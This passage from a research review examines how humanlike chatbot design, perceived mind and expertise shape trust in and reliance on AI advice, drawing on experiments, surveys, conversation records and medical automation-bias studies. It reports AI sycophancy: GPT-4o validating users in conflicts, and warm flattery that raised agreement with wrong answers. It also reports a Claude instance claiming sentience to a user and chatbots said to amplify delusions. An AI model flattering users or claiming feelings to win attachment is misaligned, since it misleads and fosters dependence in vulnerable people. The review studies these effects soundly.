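The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased stated trust and made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but little warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and comparing three versions on six outcomes in six countries took 108 comparisons, of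 which about five would be significant by chance alone. The contrast is worth testing in a larger study before anyone designs different chatbots for the two countries.

### Doubts, reasons and links

Small changes in how an AI system words its answers can affect how much people rely on it, even if they see no more or less of a mind in it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, using answers they had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. The AI system got half of the questions wrong. For one group, half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", whether or not they were right.

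People in this group agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no expressions of doubt. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%, which was close to the 74.2% accuracy of people who had no AI system. The expressions of doubt did not show which answers were wrong, but they seem to have prompted people to check. Participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

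Expressing doubt about itself did not make the machine seem more human, which was one way the researchers had thought it might win more trust. Ratings of anthropomorphism were 3.00 with the first-person phrases and 3.07 without any, which was not a significant difference. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that weren't significant. However, their effects on agreement and accuracy didn't differ significantly from those of the first-person phrases either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the word "I" made the difference.

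Explanations have a less welcome effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from Theta, the fictitious LLM from the study of the three videos. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages accuracy over right and wrong answers.

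| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People were more likely to agree with Theta when it gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what they already thought.

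Participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and the benefit could disappear with worse ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Fluent, confident prose may work in a similar way. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that a single authoritative answer can reduce scrutiny and anchor even cautious users on the first thing they read. A user may copy such an answer to save effort rather than out of trust. Explanations and fluency might still work partly by making a system seem more intelligent, and so leading people to see a mind in it, but the experiment with Theta did not measure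 this.

### Agreement and warmth

People also trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, participants told they were justified rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model's competence and morality more, and were more willing to use it again.

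In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read one AI response. This time the researchers varied the style as well as the verdict, making some responses sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The verdict mattered much more than how human the AI sounded. The friendly style had no detectable effect on how people judged the dispute. It raised moral trust, but judging from the published coefficients, only when the response told people they were wrong.

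Neither experiment had a neutral version, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Accepting flattery also isn't clearly deference, because someone who hears that she was right doesn't have to give up her own judgement. The people GPT-4o criticized are a better test of deference, because they had to decide whether to accept an unwelcome verdict.

Agreeable advice may also leave decisions unchanged. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a charitable donation with an LLM, with another person or with no one. Participants preferred the LLM's advice, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. The LLM had adapted to each user's outlook, and an adviser that does this is unlikely to change the user's decision. The comparison with human advice is less reliable, because only 64% of those who talked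 to a person believed they had.

The best recent evidence that a humanlike style can increase reliance on wrong answers is *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to continue. The facts were the same in both versions. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the other one, even though a web search was one click away.

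This supports the first and last parts of the chain but not the middle, because Yazan and colleagues measured how warm the chatbot seemed, not whether people saw a mind in it. "Amazing question!" is flattering as well as friendly. Participants also saw the chatbot's answer before giving their own, so some may have had no opinion to change.

Whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Some always checked and others never did, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. The researchers treat this trust as something participants had before the task, but they measured it afterward, so checking answers could have affected it.

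### Moral advice

Moral advice is a better test of whether perceived experience matters than population figures, which have right answers that a machine can give without feelings. People might want a moral adviser who cares. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first chatted about stress for around six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, or formal and competent. They then read a moral dilemma that either was or wasn't a matter of life and death, and the chatbot recommended either accepting some harm to prevent more or refusing to cause any harm.

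Style alone had little effect on how much moral agency or emotion people saw in the chatbot. When the stakes were low, the warm chatbot seemed more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, people saw more of both qualities in the competent chatbot, particularly if it recommended accepting a smaller harm. Zhang suggests that people may have taken this recommendation as concern for saving as many lives as possible. If so, a chatbot's recommendation can make it seem caring even when its style doesn't.

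The experiment had eight combinations of style, severity and recommendation, with about 56 people in each, so the finer patterns need replication. It measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether they changed their minds about the dilemma.

Perceived intelligence may also affect moral trust. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* uses nine studies with 3,895 participants to examine whether people infer that an AI system is moral from how intelligent it seems. That inference would be a mistake, because a system can be very good at reaching a bad goal. It would also extend the link between perceived intelligence and advice-taking to moral questions, where intelligence doesn't guarantee good advice.

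### Why the results differ

The two studies don't consistently show that humanlike design changes what people say but not what they do. The country task fits that pattern, since attributed consciousness went with stated trust but not with switching. The driving simulator shows the reverse, because Iris changed people's reactions without clearly changing what they said. However, the two behaviours have little in common, since people can't easily control how far their heart rate rises in a crash but can take as long as they like to think about a question on Colombia.

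Voice might explain part of the difference, since Iris spoke and the chatbots in the later studies used only text. But a voice alone doesn't seem to be enough. The synthetic voice that Cohn and others tested did not significantly change overall trust. A voice may matter more in a moving car, where the passenger can't stop to check and has to know what will happen next.

The studies also involved different kinds of trust. A driver depends on the car's competence, while a player in the money game depends on the chatbot's goodwill. Perceived intelligence is relevant to judging competence but nearly useless for judging goodwill, so there is no reason to expect mind attribution to have a single effect on trust.

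The stakes were low in almost all of these studies. The crash was simulated, the dilemmas were imaginary, and a wrong answer about a country had no consequences for participants. When a mistake would be serious, people may check advice more carefully, as a doctor might before acting on a recommendation, or they may rely more on an adviser because they are frightened. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to medical or financial advice, or to emotional support in a crisis.

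The largest gap in the evidence is on personal advice. Colombatto and colleagues point out that the capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence when the question is about a relationship or someone's mental health. A person who asks a companion chatbot whether to leave her partner can't look up the answer, and she has some reason to care whether the chatbot understands what it is like to be unhappy. Seeing experience in the chatbot could then make her more likely to follow its advice, even though seeing experience was associated with less switching in the country task.

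Researchers could study this with real decisions that are easy to reverse, such as whether to accept an invitation or raise a complaint with a flatmate. Participants would first record which way they were leaning. A chatbot would then argue for the other side. It would give everyone equally good reasons, but it would seem more capable of feeling to some participants than to others. A week later, the researchers would ask what each person had done.

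## Surveys, long trials and records of real use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and the researchers chose the system and often the topic. In ordinary life people choose both, and some talk to the same chatbot for months. Surveys, longer trials and records of real conversations come closer to ordinary use, but they make causes harder to identify because heavy users differ from other people in more than their chatbot use.

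### How many people think AI is conscious

The two-thirds figure given earlier comes from Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), a survey of 300 US adults. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) summarized the result as "Most people say yes", but the figure includes everyone who put the chance of consciousness above zero. Metzgar notes that respondents who used ChatGPT more often also attributed more consciousness to it.

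The Sentience Institute, a US research organization, has surveyed people since 2021 on whether sentient AI already exists. That year, before ChatGPT's release, 18% of US adults said yes. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. The margin of error was about 2.3 points, so there is no sign of a rise, even though millions of people talked to an LLM for the first time in those three years. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a similar figure of around 20% and adds that people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

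These totals depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked separately whether AI could ever be sentient, whether any existing AI is, and whether ChatGPT is. In the 2024 sample, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, twice as many as thought it already existed. The 10% mentioned earlier comes from a question about ChatGPT alone, and a person can suspect that a secret laboratory has built a sentient AI without thinking that ChatGPT is sentient.

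The Global Dialogues survey covered more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. Shevlin reports that about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. But AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid* describes what seems to be the same result as 36.3% who felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". If that wording is closer to the survey question, some of these people may have felt understood without thinking the AI was conscious. "At some point" would also include people who had the impression only briefly.

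Agnew, of the organization that runs the survey, lists some of the answers respondents chose when asked what had given them the impression. Forty-nine chose one about the AI slowly changing its tone, 45 agreed that it "was able to give the feedback I expected", and 38 chose one about it selecting the tasks they needed. The last two answers would also describe a good search engine. A "yes" might express a conviction, a hunch or a compliment. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, a 2026 philosophy paper, points out that nobody has systematically investigated which states of mind people express when they call a chatbot conscious.

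Surveys can disagree even about plain behavior. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used an LLM in the past week. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap, particularly as use in the past week sounds like the stricter test. If the choice of sample and question can change answers this much when people report their own behavior, it can change answers about consciousness at least as much.

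### Why frequent users might see more of a mind

People who find chatbots lifelike may use them more, and this alone could produce a strong link between using ChatGPT and seeing consciousness in it. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 adults are inclined to see minds in machines, and 60% of them use a chatbot daily, compared with 30% of the other 700. There would then be 390 daily users, of whom 180 (46%) would see a mind in the chatbot, compared with 20% of the other 610 people. In a survey, daily users would be more than twice as likely to see a mind in it, even though nobody had changed their view.

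Pauketat and colleagues provide an example of how misleading such comparisons can be. Alongside their representative sample, they surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, the site that supplied participants for the Replika trial. The Prolific group had more experience with AI: 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Yet only 11% thought sentient AI existed, and they also scored lower on an index of how much mind they saw in AI (40.6 against 45.6).

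Within the samples, however, the relationship was reversed, and people who read and watched more about AI tended to score higher on the index. Both patterns can hold because the samples differ in other ways. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and less religious, though the differences the researchers measured did not explain the gap. They conclude that it would be hard to adjust Prolific results statistically to produce national estimates. This is a problem for the field because many of its experiments recruit from Prolific. Such an experiment can still establish that a cue has an effect in its sample, but the average level of mind attribution may differ from the national average by several points.

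### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest large trial of a general-purpose chatbot described here. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third typed, a third spoke to a neutral, professional voice, and a third spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. The researchers also randomly assigned what people talked about: anything they liked, a daily personal subject such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal one such as how historical events shaped technology.

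The trial measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does harm. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that both voices left people slightly less lonely and less dependent than text did when they spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

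The first result compares people who spent the same time talking, which is a reason to distrust it. The assigned interface changed how long people talked, with averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, but six minutes was typical for the engaging voice. Matching people on time compares keen users of text with average users of the engaging voice, which loses much of the benefit of random assignment. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse than voice even if the interface makes no difference.

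Time spent with the chatbot was the better predictor. In every condition, people who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and be lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for the breakup. To find out whether longer use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to assign the time, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

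The chatbot may not have caused the slight fall in average loneliness mentioned earlier. In a seven-day trial reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness also fell in the control condition.

After four weeks of use, Fang and colleagues asked people how they saw the chatbot, though they did not measure mind attribution itself. People who felt that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognized their distress and showed concern spent more time with other people. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, and the coefficient for trust (0.13) was about three times as large as the one for shared emotion (0.04). Because the questions came at the end, dependence could have produced the trust. The researchers treat these links as hypotheses, which seems right.

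The trial is also a poor test of whether a voice makes people see more of a mind over time, because the versions differed in content as well as in voice. Classifiers labelled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because they didn't want others to overhear their problems.

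The null result for voice and text may not apply to people who seek out a chatbot companion, because the participants had no particular reason to want one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that each received $100 for completing the study, and Fang and colleagues report that 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

### What companion users write

People who use chatbots as companions discuss them on Reddit without a researcher prompting them. In *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, Banks and Li (2026) collected discussions of companionship from forums devoted to AI. They searched for words known to signal that a writer sees agency or experience in something, added others they found in the posts, and checked which topics these words appeared alongside. They wanted to avoid relying on questionnaires, in which people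 may give the answer they think is respectable.

Only a small set of words were reasonable markers of mind perception, and some of those were linked to critical discussions of whether a companion is authentic, and to philosophical and ethical speculation. Counting uses of "feel" can't distinguish a user who writes "she really feels things" from one who writes "it can't feel anything, and I wish people would stop pretending". If people tend to use mental words when they argue about whether companions are real, a forum where those words are common may have many users who doubt it.

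The choice of forum also affects the results. *Simulated selves* compared how students and Reddit users wrote about AI companions. The students mostly kept an analytical distance, while the Reddit users often described the AI as a partner with emotional depth, especially when writing about vulnerable moments. *My Boyfriend is AI* analyses a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, where pictures of the user and chatbot as a couple are among the main subjects. People who join a group with that name already have such a relationship or are curious about one, and those who tried a companion and found it dull have little reason to post.

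*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tries to address this by following Reddit users over time. The researchers matched people who took up companion chatbots with similar people who hadn't, then compared how the two groups' language changed. Companion users came to express more emotion and grief and to write more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching removes differences already visible in people's earlier posts, but not the effects of something that happened just before they downloaded the app, such as a bereavement, which might explain some of the increase in grief.

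### Treating a chatbot as an authority

Companies that run chatbots can study real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The researchers then worked from summaries of similar conversations.

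One scale measured authority projection, or treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. Calling Claude the expert on a subject counted as mild, regularly placing its judgement above one's own as moderate, and submitting to it completely as severe. Severe authority projection occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user were notably more common, appearing in about one in 300.

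When users did treat Claude as an authority, they most often cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for routine decisions, and a smaller number addressed it as a god, parent or spouse. Not all of this was sincere, since the summaries include creative roleplay and code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The classifier also flagged conversations in which the user made Claude grovel, which were the second most common type.

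Users handed over decisions much more often than they deferred to Claude as an authority. In 13,172 conversations, roughly 0.9% of the total, they delegated personal choices or actions to a moderate or severe degree. Typically the user asked what to say to a partner or an ex, and Claude wrote the complete message. A person can do this without believing Claude has a mind, just as they could copy a letter from a book of model letters. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from harm, since following an adviser can be consistent with one's own values. They looked separately for evidence that people had acted against those values, such as regret at having sent a message that "wasn't me", and found it in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, because most people who regret a message don't come back to tell the chatbot.

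Such signs were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it. This is the closest evidence in these records of a link between seeing a mind in an AI and deferring to it, but it is weak. Neither scale measures mind attribution, and the same model rated both authority and regret from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score high on everything. The accuracy check was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would pass even if the human chose "moderate".

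The rates also measure shares of conversations rather than shares of people. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 39% of LLM users said they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe dependency in only 3,850 conversations, about 0.26% of those they analyzed. The two results are compatible. Someone who has 40 conversations with Claude about recipes and one that shows moderate or severe dependency adds 41 conversations to the total but only one to the 3,850. The pollsters also asked whether people relied on chatbots too much, whereas a moderate rating required difficulty functioning without one.

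Users' ratings are a weak safeguard. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share fell below average only when people had acted or made a judgement in a way that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but the pattern makes sense because someone who believes something false doesn't know it is false.

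### ELIZA and Tom

Accounts of people confiding in chatbots are much older than LLMs. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he proposed recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

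The anecdotes don't support so strong a conclusion. People who have typed something private don't want their boss to read it, and they would object just as strongly if it were in a diary. The secretary's request is good evidence that she was confiding in the program, but we can infer little from it about whether she thought the program understood her. The social-rules account explains her request at least as well as a delusion does.

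Shevlin recounts a more recent case, which the television producer Rob Burley described in the *Times*. Burley had formed an intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Claude, which claimed to be sentient and asked him to recognize that consciousness can emerge in unexpected forms. ELIZA made no such claims. Together, the two cases show that people can confide in a program that makes no claims about itself, and that an assistant sold for general use can become a close friend.

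Neither case can show how often this happens, because people don't write to the *Times* about routine uses of chatbots. Burley's story also can't establish that Tom's claims drew him in. He might have become just as fond of a chatbot that denied being sentient, and a user who is already fond of a chatbot may steer it toward such claims. The same difficulty arises with the more serious cases that the press calls "AI psychosis", in which chatbots are said to amplify or help create delusions. A person may talk to a chatbot all night because he is already becoming ill. A complete transcript and a medical history could show whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

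### Where the designs agree

The table sets four patterns from ordinary or prolonged use beside the nearest experimental result.

| Pattern | Nearest experimental result | How self-selection could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT more see more consciousness in it | Reading examples or chatting increased perceived agency and sometimes experience | People who find chatbots lifelike use them more |
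| People who talked to ChatGPT longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent | The assigned interface had no significant effect | People having a bad month talk longer |
| Reddit users describe companions as partners with feelings | A warm style increased perceived experience | People without such a relationship don't join or post |
| Claude users who treat it as an authority show more signs of acting against their values | The companion video increased mind attribution but not agreement with an LLM | People in a crisis look for someone to take charge, and also make choices they regret |

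The records match the experiments most closely on what kind of mind people defer to. Users who treated Claude as an authority mostly cast it as an expert or mentor, and in the country task, taking advice was associated with perceived intelligence, not perceived experience. Self-selection is less of a concern here because the two studies recruited people so differently.

The studies agree less on attachment. Attachment to Claude was associated with more signs of regretted action, whereas perceived experience was associated with slightly less advice-taking in the country task. The personal subject matter of the Claude conversations may explain the difference, as Colombatto and colleagues' point about emotional advice would suggest. It is equally possible that people who grow attached to a chatbot are already in more turbulent relationships and would have sent messages they regretted anyway.

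The findings conflict most on whether exposure to AI makes people see more of a mind in it. Showing people what a chatbot can do led them to see more of a mind in it within a single session, but the share of Americans who think sentient AI exists was the same in 2024 as before ChatGPT. The effect of a demonstration may wear off. Or people may come to credit chatbots with more thought and planning without changing their view of whether any machine can feel, and a question about sentience would not measure that change.

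## Do experts resist better than novices?

Frequent users of AI tend to see more of a mind in it, but frequent use is only one kind of expertise. A machine-learning engineer knows how a chatbot produces a cover letter, a recruiter knows what a good letter looks like, and someone who has written fifty letters with the chatbot knows what it usually gets wrong. Studies of "experts" often merge these kinds of knowledge, though each could protect against a different mistake. The engineer has the most reason to doubt that the chatbot has feelings. The recruiter is the most likely to notice when it gives bad advice about a paragraph, but could still believe that it has feelings.

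### What AI researchers believe

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults. Some people in each group estimated how likely it was that an AI system able to perceive and feel already existed. The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were 12.5% and 16.3%, only about 0.16 standard deviations apart. Half of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 24%. The researchers therefore disagreed with one another much more than they differed, on average, from the public.

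Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the public's. The researchers gave a median chance of 10% that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with the public's 25%.

The two groups differed more clearly on which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. There was no such majority among the researchers for any task on the list. Someone who thinks only a feeling being can be a therapist has a reason to see feelings in a chatbot that does the job well. Most researchers lack that reason, so the two groups' views on whether chatbots have feelings could diverge as the chatbots improve.

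Philosophers were more sceptical than the average for either group. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and philosophers specialize in what consciousness is, not in how LLMs work. Technical knowledge doesn't settle the question either. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of, so an engineer who accepts one of them could see an LLM's inner workings as a reason to take the possibility that it is conscious seriously.

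Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness. Only 42% of the practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI will ever need protections like human rights, so they were not clearly more dismissive than the public.

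But the public sample was unusual. The researchers recruited partly through Reddit and a survey-exchange website. Of the public respondents, 30% worked in technology and 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society. People who dislike AI may say it can't think partly to object to it, which would make this sample look more sceptical than the general public.

### Belief and first impressions

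In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Loakman and Lin describe this as one of the first notable cases of a specialist making such a claim, which most of the field dismissed. The case shows that technical knowledge doesn't guarantee scepticism. It can't show how often specialists reach the same conclusion, because an engineer who decided a model wasn't sentient would be unlikely to make the news. It also doesn't show that Lemoine had a stronger first impression than his colleagues, who may have had the same impression and dismissed it.

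Surveys have the same limitation, because they record what people believe when they stop to think. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer. A researcher who puts the chance of AI consciousness at 1% might likewise feel rude closing the window before a chatbot has said goodbye. Reeves and Nass predicted this kind of reaction, and a difference between experts' and novices' survey answers doesn't contradict them.

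*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) measured the two kinds of response separately, as "mindful" anthropomorphism, which is a considered judgement, and "mindless" anthropomorphism, which doesn't require one. Giving the chatbot a persona had a significant effect only on the mindless kind. But the analysis covered just 76 people, so it could easily have missed an effect on considered judgement.

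Researchers could compare first impressions by asking AI specialists and other people to rate how much of a mind chatbots seem to have, either within a second or two or with no time limit. If specialists have the same first impression as everyone else and then correct it, they should be more sceptical than others only when they have time to think. If they see less of a mind from the start, they should be more sceptical even when rushed.

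### Knowing more and seeing more

Kang and colleagues found that people who knew more about LLMs tended to think AI consciousness was more likely (rank correlation 0.34), as did people who used chatbots more often (0.31). The first result is the opposite of what the three-factor theory predicts for people who know how a system works.

The knowledge score may not measure that kind of understanding very well. It combined six items, each scored from 0 to 3, on how LLMs learn, how they operate and how to use them. These appear to be self-ratings, so a keen user could score fairly well without knowing much about how the models work. The average was 7.8 out of 18, so most participants were far from expert even by their own account.

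People who know more about AI probably also use it more, and the published correlations don't separate the two. If knowledge and use correlated at 0.6, for example, the correlation between knowledge and perceived consciousness would fall from 0.34 to about 0.20 among people who use AI equally often. Self-selection could also explain why both knowledge and use are linked to perceived consciousness.

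Experiments that teach people about AI avoid this problem. Chen's machine video barely lowered ratings of mind but made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. A little technical knowledge may help people judge an AI's advice without much changing how much of a mind they see in the AI.

Teaching people to use a chatbot may even increase mind attribution. In a study by Jinyoung Han, 23 beginners took a course in programming and text mining, using ChatGPT to help them learn. Afterward, they saw ChatGPT's psychology as more humanlike and trusted it more, but were also more concerned about privacy. The study had no comparison group, and the course combined instruction with hours of practice, so the instruction may not have caused these changes. A beginner whose first program works thanks to ChatGPT has good reason to trust it more, and may also credit it with more understanding.

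A trial could separate the effects of different lessons by randomly assigning people to them. Some could learn how the system works, as voice-assistant users did in Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024), *Effects of AI understanding-training on AI literacy, usage, self-determined interactions, and anthropomorphization*. Others could learn how its humanlike features influence people and what to do about it, as in the online modules of *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions* (2025). The trial would need to measure both mind attribution and responses to wrong advice, because a lesson could easily change one and not the other.

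### Doctors who get wrong advice

Most evidence on whether subject knowledge helps comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice and count their mistakes. Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong.

For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had produced it, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

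The radiologists were right more often than the other doctors, but both groups were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Some of these doctors might have been wrong anyway, but we can't tell how many because nobody in the experiment worked without advice.

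Two years later, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. The radiologists graded each mammogram on the standard BI-RADS scale after seeing a grade supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists and by 37 points among the most experienced.

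In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. False AI findings made inexperienced readers much less likely to rate a scan as unremarkable but did not change how often very experienced readers did so. The table compares results with and without the wrong advice, where "without" means correct advice for the X-rays and mammograms and no AI for the brain scans. The X-ray figures are estimates from the published shares of doctors who were right both times, once or never.

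| Task and measure | Readers | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: correct diagnosis | Internal and emergency doctors | about 75% | about 38% |
| | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Mammograms: correct grade | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans: rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
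| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers did better in all three studies when the advice was wrong, but only the brain-scan study suggests that experience protected them completely. That study had nine readers in total, so one or two unusually careful people could account for the result.

The kind of experience may matter more than the number of years. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents (doctors in specialist training). In cases of cancer, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents. Advanced residents who had completed a placement in breast imaging performed about as well with misleading estimates as with good ones.

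Other studies give less reason to think that experts resist better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes the effect of expertise on clinicians' actions as mixed. In an earlier version of the review, four of 11 studies found that experts followed AI advice less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. Following advice less often doesn't necessarily mean resisting wrong advice better, since experts may reject good advice too.

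### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. In mid-2025, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the rest.

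The physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations for three cases contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the three cases were about 40 points lower.

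The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to prevent automation bias. The training may still have helped, but every participant had received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT.

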